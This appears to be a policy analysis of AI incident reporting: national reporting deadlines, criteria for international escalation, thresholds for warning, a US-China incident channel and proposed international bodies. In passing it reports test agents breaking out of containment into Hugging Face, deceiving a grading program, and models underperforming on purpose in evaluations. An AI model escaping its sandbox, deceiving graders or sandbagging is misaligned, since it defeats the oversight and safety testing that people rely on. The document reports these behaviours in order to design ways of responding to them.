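| EU AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Legal duty in force since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
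| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
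| China's emergency plan and guidelines | An AI security incident, at one of four levels of severity | 1 to 4 hours if it also counts as a serious cybersecurity incident | Cyberspace regulators, or the police and sector regulators for critical infrastructure | Plan issued in February 2025, guidelines updated in September 2025 |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. These run from when a company learns that its model was involved or, for a cybersecurity breach, that there is a reasonable likelihood it was.

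Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the code has no separate channel for reporting near misses. The AI Office may learn of a near miss connected with a serious incident only from a four-weekly update, or from a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends. The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will probably have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed its main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

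SB 53 is narrower and slower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm; the fourth is a model dangerously deceiving its developer. The law allows 15 days to report, which Gomez and colleagues consider a long time when a cyberattack could spread much faster. New York's limit of 72 hours would be an improvement, but that law does not take effect until January, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

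China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The country's guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories, but they are only recommendations to companies. Its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set firm deadlines, giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report and most other operators four. The Chinese government could therefore hear about a break-in by an AI agent the same day, while California might not hear about a similar one for two weeks.

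None of these rules requires a government to warn another, though a report to the AI Office does reach an institution that serves 27 countries.

### Eight questions for deciding what goes abroad

Gomez and colleagues wanted to add the missing step between a national report and an international response. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent in AI rules or another field, and were practical to assess with limited information. An assessor works through the resulting eight questions in order. Every case has one of three outcomes: an escalation, which mobilizes other countries; an alert, which gives them information or support; or a discard.

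| Question | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | AI was in the causal chain, even if confidence is low | Continue; otherwise discard |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Every field is in scope, including military use | Continue |
| 3. Is it an emergency that cannot wait for proof of harm? | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; stolen weights of a dangerous model, with containment unconfirmed; or a developer without confirmed ability to correct or stop its system | Escalate at once |
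| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | A related incident with the same technical cause within about 30 days, the same setting of use within 60, or the same behaviour in different models within 90 | Assess the incidents together |
| 5. How bad is the harm? | Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale, in any one category of harm | Escalate |
| 6. Is it crossing borders? | Confirmed harm in two or more countries, or harm still spreading across borders that is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain | Escalate; alert if it is spreading across borders but neither condition applies |
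| 7. Will permanent damage affect other countries? | Some of the harm is irreversible and has consequences abroad, even if the incident is contained | Escalate |
| 8. Was it a near miss? | It would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries | Alert; otherwise discard |

Question 3 matters most for frontier AI. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in these cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the first event to the harm. For example, a developer whose weights have been stolen cannot see what the thief does with them. The wording about control also means that a developer must escalate unless it has confirmed that it can stop its system.

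Much of this comes from older reporting systems. The emergencies in question 3 follow the World Health Organization's list of diseases that always require notice. Question 6 resembles the nuclear accident convention, under which reporting depends on whether the effects could cross a border, however serious they are at home. Assessing related incidents together comes from DORA, an EU law on computer failures in finance. Under DORA, several minor failures with the same apparent cause count as a major incident if they jointly meet its criteria within six months. The criteria include easily checked thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. The reporting of near misses follows precedents in aviation and the chemical industry.

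Gomez and colleagues do not set a deadline for the escalations they propose. Another law they studied, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, would be a good model. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month, so a company can send the first warning before it understands what happened.

The eight questions leave out intent because an assessor can rarely determine it in the first hours. Health rules likewise apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Leaving intent out makes sense when deciding whether to send a warning, but the government that receives the warning will immediately want to know whether somebody ordered the attack. The warning should therefore state what the sender knows about intent, even if that is nothing.

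Of the ten documented incidents in the test, five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to discards. The criteria worked well for distinct events with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool against infrastructure in several countries. They worked less well for harm that builds up across many users. Neither the mass creation of sexualized deepfakes nor reports of psychological harm among chatbot users reached level 4 in any category, despite reported deaths in the chatbot case. The test escalated both only because the harm crossed borders. It also discarded Israel's reported use of AI to select targets because the use was military, although question 2 contains no exclusions.

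The test gives only limited support for the criteria. The same people wrote and applied them, and they already knew how the incidents had turned out, so the test shows little about how well a duty officer could apply the criteria at night or how many false alarms would result. Question 6 also has a gap. It covers how many countries have suffered harm, but not whether a victim's government knows about it. The Medicare breach was confined to Australia and had ended long before OpenAI discovered it, so on its own it would probably have led to an alert at most. A rule that a foreign victim's government must always be told of a confirmed intrusion would close this gap with little extra effort.

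### A lower threshold at home

Ortega sets a much lower threshold, any event that weakens a company's written safety argument, because under his proposal companies report only to their own government. Suppose a company has claimed that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit a software flaw. If a customer with that background uses the model to do so, the company must report it within 24 hours, even if the customer causes no damage.

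The government agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary. It could also test the system extensively, examine some of its inner workings and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

The two proposals would work well together. The national agency would collect many early reports under Ortega's rule and use the eight questions to decide which ones to send abroad. His rule adapts to each new system, but it lets the company write the claims that determine what counts as an incident, so a company could reduce what it has to report by claiming less. The agency would therefore have to reject vague claims before a system is released. The rule covers only public releases, though Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such arguments for systems they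 use internally.

### How sure should a government be before it warns?

Neither proposal specifies how likely an incident must be before a government sends a warning. A simple calculation can supply that number. Let p be the probability that the incident is real, B the loss that a timely warning would avert, and C the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent leads to an expected avoidable loss of p × B. Sending the warning leads to an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The government should warn when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

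p > C / (B + C).

The threshold is 1% if B is 99 times C, and 50% if they are equal, as they may be for a costly shutdown. The table uses invented values for four actions and compares them with the earlier sensor calculation, in which the chance of a real incident was 0.9% after one alert, 45% after two independent alerts and 98.6% after three.

| Action | Loss averted for every $1 a false alarm costs | Act when the probability exceeds | Independent alerts needed |
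|---|---|---|---|
| Private message to another country's duty office | $99 | 1% | Two (one falls just short) |
| Public warning | $9 | 10% | Two |
| Shutdown of a busy data centre | $1 | 50% | Three |
| Attack on servers in another country | 11 cents | 90% | Three |

Notification and forceful response need different thresholds because mistaken force can do far more harm. A mistaken private message wastes a few hours of somebody's time, while a mistaken shutdown may cut off a hospital and a mistaken attack may start a conflict. A single threshold for both would send warnings too late or permit force too early. Messages can also improve later decisions. A government that puts the probability of an incident at 2% can ask a partner government to check its records, and the reply may raise the estimate to 60% or lower it almost to zero.

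B is the loss that the warning averts, which may be much smaller than the total damage. If the other country can do nothing with the information, B is zero and there is no practical reason to send the warning. B also shrinks with delay, so if a government investigates further to become more certain, its warning may come too late to help.

The formula assumes that the sender cares about everyone's losses. Suppose a warning would avert $99 million of damage abroad but only $1 million at home, and a false alarm would cost the sender $1 million. A government that counted only its own losses would warn only if the threat was more than 50% likely to be real, while one that counted everyone's losses would warn at about 1%. If the government also expected to lose $1 million after a true warning, it would have no selfish reason to warn even if it was certain. South Africa suffered this kind of loss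 when other countries banned its flights after it reported Omicron. Governments can use written thresholds to commit in advance to counting their partners' losses. The thresholds will work better if the partners also promise not to punish a country for an honest report.

### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how the eight questions might work in practice. On 27 June, OpenAI had one security alert, which its staff traced to a hacking test. They knew of no harm and saw no sign that they had lost control, so they had nothing to report to other countries.

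By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. It had taken the store offline, so it could reasonably claim to be in control, and it knew of no damage outside the company. Only question 8 remained. Other developers run similar tests, so the same failure could plausibly occur elsewhere, but whether it would have caused severe harm was a matter of judgement. A cautious assessor could have issued an alert that day, six days before the break-in. OpenAI's staff would probably have answered no to question 8, since the company let the tests resume on 7 July.

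The case for escalation became clear on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Nobody knew whose agent it was, so no developer had confirmed that it could stop the agent. Read literally, question 3 requires immediate escalation here, so the case would have gone to other countries that day, four days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. Foreign governments could have read Hugging Face's announcement anyway, but an escalation would have prompted each of them to ask its own developers whether the agent was theirs.

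Someone would still have had to apply the criteria. The reporting duties in California and the European code fall on developers, but Hugging Face was the victim. It reported the incident to the police, who would have needed to pass it to an office that handled AI incidents.

OpenAI made the link on 20 July and published its role the next day, before either of the legal deadlines that might have applied. The European code's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, if the code covers a research model that the company never meant to release. Nobody was hurt, but the agents' attempts to deceive the grading program might have qualified for reporting under SB 53, with a report due by 4 August.

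### Objections to fixed thresholds

A written threshold lets investigators who later obtain a company's logs show that it should have reported an incident. Without one, a company that keeps quiet breaks no rule. A threshold could still encourage under-reporting, because a company can decide that an event fell just below it, or avoid looking closely if the reporting period starts only on discovery. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it. The reporting period should therefore start when the company reasonably suspects an incident. The national agency should also accept reports from victims and, as Ortega suggests, from consumers and companies that build on the model.

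The risk of sending too many warnings is more serious. With a 1% threshold, about 99 of every 100 warnings that barely meet it will be false, and officials may learn to ignore later ones. National offices can prevent much of this by first looking for a second independent alert, which removed about 99% of the false alarms in the sensor example. Each message should also include the sender's estimate of the probability that the warning is correct, so that the recipient doesn't treat a 2% warning like a 60% one.

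Some of the criteria would themselves produce too many reports. According to Gomez and colleagues, more than a third of recent AI incidents have no known developer, so a literal reading of question 3 could require escalating every petty break-in by an unidentified agent. Assessors should probably also require signs that the agent is still active or unusually capable. Harm from widely used chatbots would trigger reports constantly, because it crosses borders every week. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise abnormally above a baseline, but there is no agreed baseline for chatbots yet.

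Thresholds also become outdated. A limit based on computing power may exclude a smaller model that is just as dangerous, and a list of emergencies can cover only the ones its writers imagined. Gomez and colleagues propose reviewing their list regularly, citing the EU's annual review of prohibited AI practices as a precedent. The general questions about harm and spread should stay useful longer than the list because they do not depend on a particular technology.

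A dangerous model could also stay below a threshold based on tests of its abilities, since researchers have found that some models deliberately underperform during evaluations. Rules based on what a system does in use would be harder to evade, but they can be triggered only after it has begun to misbehave.

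## What have the United States and China agreed on AI incidents?

The United States and China agreed on 25 September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By 21 November it was still not publicly clear what should trigger a warning, which office would send it or whether anyone would be on duty at night to read it. The two governments have talked about AI on and off for three years, but they have announced more talks than they have held.

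### From Woodside to Washington

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies, and no second meeting followed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who took part. Diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, and neither government sent an institution with both the skill to judge frontier models and authority over them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

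In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was probably easy to reach, because neither side had to accept inspections or give up anything it was known to want.

Interest returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, says that Mythos seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of frontier models, and that it also worried Chinese experts. Elmgren had just been to China with two other American researchers. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), their account of the trip, reports that they found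 a basis for structured talks on loss of control.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start discussing a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). No talks took place within eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead an American delegation in September, but that the agenda and participants were still undecided.

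Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September and focused on creating an incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dangers he mentioned included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, 2026, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*). He may have mentioned agents this time because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face since his remarks in May.

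Trump's comments before the summit did not suggest that he would sign an AI safety agreement. He wrote that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The American wording in the table comes from Berkowitz, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and a close Russian translation in *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* by BelTA, Belarus's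 state news agency.

| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries have established it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | No later than November 2026 | "In November 2026" |
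| The channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement |

The dates differ only slightly. Only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October, but both deadlines are 30 November. Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange, so they apparently count the September talks as the first.

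The two governments also differ over terminology. Trump announced that Xi liked the new name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". In other words, China does not object to the American term but will keep using "AI" itself.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. By that definition, none of the incidents of 2026 would qualify for the American version of the channel, but the Trump administration doesn't seem to intend this. On 29 September the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and in documents other than statutes, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*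 (2026), so in Washington the two terms now mean the same thing. The difference in wording should therefore do little harm as long as the negotiators define an incident by what happened and not by what the technology is called.

Neither text defines an incident or obliges a government to report one. The two countries have promised a line for warnings, and carrying warnings is the least demanding function an international body could perform. Separately from the AI item, the Chinese account says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It isn't clear which arrangement would apply if a military drone malfunctioned.

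### What officials have settled since

Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He did not define "serious", which is the nearest thing to a threshold that either government has offered, or specify the channel's hours, staff or procedure.

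Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and ensure that humans always control it, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed more specifically that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his account with the report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has Xi calling for human control of AI in general and doesn't mention the military. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond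 the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it rests so far on an American official's description of a private conversation, and it is unclear which military actions would count as "major".

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance it, but that doesn't mean officials held a session with an agenda. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported China's commerce ministry's announcement that a joint Board of Trade, another product of these summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. A government that wanted credit for a first AI session could have announced it the same way, so I suspect there hadn't been one by then. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in December.

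Outside experts disagree about what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents.

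### Three designs for the channel

Researchers have offered far more detail than the governments have. The table compares three proposals, two of which share an author.

| | Ruhl, 2024 | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A new hotline, or an agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones | A standing dialogue with a coordinating group and subgroups | A channel for urgent notices, inside or beside the official dialogue |
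| Participants | National leaders and armed forces | Appointed representatives, technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists | Civilian agencies, with technical staff |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI, including other countries' systems | Civilian and military AI | Malfunction, loss of control, theft, misuse by non-state groups and accidental harm across borders |
| Message content | Reports of accidents, perhaps also notices of major training runs and new military systems | Shared definitions, routine information, incident notices and reviews afterwards | Technical facts about an incident |
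| Safeguards | Separate from export controls; leaders get used to hotlines | Regular meetings, a narrow subject and a gradual start | Voluntary, with regular use outside emergencies and no exchange of intelligence |

Ruhl models his hotline on Cold War practice, especially the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure, and has minutes to consult the United States. A hotline suits the first case because the caller knows what has happened and only has to convince the other side. In the second, the leaders would be discussing a technical problem that neither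 understands, without an expert on the call.

Notifying the other side about major training runs, as Ruhl suggests, would also be much more intrusive than warning it of an accident or a missile launch. A training run is a commercial secret, and the rival may have no other way to learn of it.

Godek and Elmgren propose starting a dialogue before an emergency occurs. Participants would first agree on what counts as an incident, then set procedures for notification, and review each incident afterwards. Companies would take part, which makes sense because they hold most of the evidence. The military side would run partly through existing defence channels, adapted to cover AI in physical systems such as drones and ships. A dialogue this broad would give officials plenty to do between crises, but it would also create many meetings that a government could cancel in protest.

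Elmgren and Koh's design is the narrowest and most practical. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers people or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's quality. They propose three tiers of use, drawing on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They point out that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which makes it useless during an intrusion.

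Suppose that an AI agent being tested at a Chinese company breaks into the computers of an American port. Under a channel like Elmgren and Koh's, American technical staff would record when the intrusion began, which systems the agent reached, what traces it left and whether it was still active. The State Department would send this information to China's foreign ministry, whose technical partners would ask Chinese developers whether they recognized the traces. China might reply that the agent was Chinese and had been stopped, or ask for another server name to check. The exchange would not require the Americans to reveal how they detected the intrusion or the Chinese to hand over their model.

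The weak point is the rule against using the channel for attribution. Elmgren and Koh want to keep accusations out of it, and they would send clearly hostile acts by a state through other mechanisms. But in the first hours nobody may know whether an intrusion is hostile, and "is this yours?", the question Hugging Face most needed to ask in July, is about attribution. The rule would work better if it banned public blame and findings about intent but let each side ask the other to check its own systems.

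### Who would answer the call

The Asia Society sees what it calls an expertise-authority gap in both governments. The people who can judge a frontier model are mostly not the people with the authority to make decisions.

The US government's largest pool of expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot stop them from releasing anything. CAISI is also politically weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The National Security Agency knows a great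 deal about hacking, but as a spy agency it is not an obvious partner for talks with Beijing.

Bessent leads the AI dialogue because it grew out of trade talks that Trump had already given him, but authority over frontier AI lies elsewhere in the US government. The Treasury has a small staff for this work and is not traditionally important in AI policy. The White House's cyber office has tried to take charge of frontier models. An executive order of 2 June gave national security agencies the lead in classified tests of models' hacking abilities and asked developers for up to 30 days' access before release, though they may decline. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It must report within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

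Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI's help, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The State Department already hosts the American half of the nuclear risk reduction centres, so it knows how to keep such an office open. This is sensible in principle, but it leaves out the Treasury, whose secretary is the only person on the American side who has been negotiating.

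China's foreign ministry represents the country in international AI talks but has little technical expertise and cannot direct the agencies that have more. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. The industry, science and planning ministries are each responsible for part of AI policy, while the police, the intelligence service and the military deal with AI's security risks. Much of the technical expertise is in research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

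Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the foreign ministry with the CAC, or letting the CAC lead. Cai Qi, who is effectively Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the CAC, so the Asia Society expects its warnings to reach senior leaders quickly. I am less sure that they would reach other countries quickly, because the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, and part of the agency's work is to control what people read. A similar instinct to control information led Chinese officials to hide SARS cases in 2003. Elmgren and Koh want the CAC to take part as a state agency and not in its second role as a party organ. That is a good rule, but the same people work in both roles.

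Neither government can fix this before the channel opens, but each could give its duty officer standing permission to acknowledge a message, send it to the technical staff and ask companies whether they recognize the evidence, without waiting for a minister. A list of six or seven facts to include in every message would also help an official who is not an engineer. The two sides would have a starting point in a framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, revised in September 2025, that grades AI risks, including loss of control.

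### Is a narrow channel worth having?

Supporters of talks argue that rivals need a channel more than friends do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees talks as a way to build confidence. The unofficial dialogue on military AI between Brookings and Tsinghua University has run since 2019, including through periods of high tension, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, favours structured talks on shared risks over trying to settle every question about AI at once.

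The argument is plausible, and events in November gave it a little support. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump three days later and talked about AI safety. However, both sides have strong reasons to protect a leaders' summit, while a night-time message to a duty office is much easier to ignore.

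ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, raises this concern, citing a call that the Chinese military refused to connect. It also recalls the cyber pledge of 2015, when the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets to help their own companies. The pledge did not last, partly because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge it. An incident channel avoids this problem if its messages stick to technical facts. Unanswered calls are a harder problem. Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian hosts and routine traffic will keep the line working. Routine traffic is more promising, because civilian diplomats couldn't find anyone to talk to after the Hainan collision in 2001. If the two offices exchange a test message every week, they will at least notice a sudden silence, and the officials will know each other's names.

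Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was for missile launches, not least because a useful warning may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information. Suspicion is already high. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, which people in Washington can easily take as a request for American technology. The Commerce Department has used export-control law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so government lawyers might well want to read a message about a similar model before it went to Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models, export controls and open-source policy off the agenda, which seems the only way to get started.

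The distrust extends beyond secrets to motives. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and they expected more American controls regardless of what the talks produced. The November chip rules are unlikely to have changed their minds. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* reported that US House Speaker Mike Johnson called alarm about AI a Chinese "psy-op". A politician who believes that may also doubt a warning from Beijing.

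Some critics worry that the channel will substitute for rules, and the Trump administration has given them reason to. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Four days after the summit, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies police themselves. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, praised the accord for requiring neither a new law nor an international agreement that might take years.

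I don't think the channel has displaced any international rules, since Trump had refused them before it existed. The lack of domestic rules is a bigger problem for the channel. Triolo says that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would open the channel anyway, because waiting for reporting to mature could take too long. They are probably right to open it first, but the United States will have less to share through it, because China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the State Department might well learn of it from the Chinese government.

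## What bodies have been proposed for allies or for all countries?

The channel between the US and China leaves out nearly every other country that an AI incident could harm. Australia, for example, would probably have learned nothing from it about OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal. Some researchers want to start with a few allies that already trust each other with secrets, while others want a body that any country could join. Most of them have given more thought to what such a body should do than to who would vote in it or pay for it.

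### Starting with allies

RAND proposed in June 2026 that the United States and Britain cooperate through shared exercises and a joint hub for threat intelligence, which is information about attackers' methods, tools and targets. The two countries are well placed to do this because they have shared intercepted communications since the Second World War. Their AI institutes also agreed to share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

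Analysts at a joint hub could compare a British cloud company's records with an American developer's, and might spot a connection that neither country would find alone. Exercises would probably be useful sooner, because they can expose weak points without anyone sharing secrets. For example, a test message to Services Australia could have revealed that staff opened its public inbox only once a day.

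The hub would have nothing to compare if a developer waited weeks before telling any government. The two members would also have to decide which others to warn. For example, the government that most needed to know about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered in August 2026, would not have been a member.

The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, suggests that the United States build defences against hostile uses of frontier AI through three overlapping circles of international cooperation. This structure would let a government share more with some partners than with others.

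### The network of AI institutes

The international network of government AI safety and security institutes is the closest thing to an existing allied body. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several institutes run the same tests on a model, sometimes in different languages, and compare their methods and results.

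The network seems to have no role in monitoring or responding to incidents. It has announced no duty office, no list of events that members must report and no procedure for investigating an accident together. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) names the network, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency) as natural homes for common incident-report formats.

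That would be a sensible first job for the network, because institute staff can read an agent's logs, which most diplomats cannot, and already know their counterparts abroad. But an institute that tests models with a company's permission may lose that permission if it also investigates the company's accidents, and China is not a member of the network. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants countries with AI institutes to work together on guidelines for AI systems that do AI research and on the technical means of verifying agreements. The network would then do preparatory work, and another body would handle emergencies.

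### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for a new agency. It proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and promote research and share its benefits.

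Belfield would build the agency in five phases:

1. National institutes test a new generation of models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and test models together.
3. Governments turn the best practices into common standards at international AI summits, perhaps with a permanent secretariat.
4. The agency checks companies' published promises against regulations and independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring.
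5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

An auditor could monitor chips remotely by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen ones. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors would then only need to examine a random sample of chips to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

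These sensors would have been almost useless in July 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI was running openly on its own systems, and a puzzle sent to the chips would not have revealed what the agents were doing. The sensors suit the agency's purpose in Belfield's plan, which is to find secret or unsafe training, but an incident body would need more than the agency's tools. The institutes' secure data-sharing in the second phase would be more useful to it.

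Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. To encourage other countries to join, he proposes a parallel Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This would be a strong incentive for countries that want to host large data centres, but it depends on a few allied countries continuing to control chip production and on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power.

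He doesn't specify a voting rule or budget for the agency, or say who would act if monitoring revealed an emergency. He accepts that building it could take decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s, at least thirteen years after its founding.

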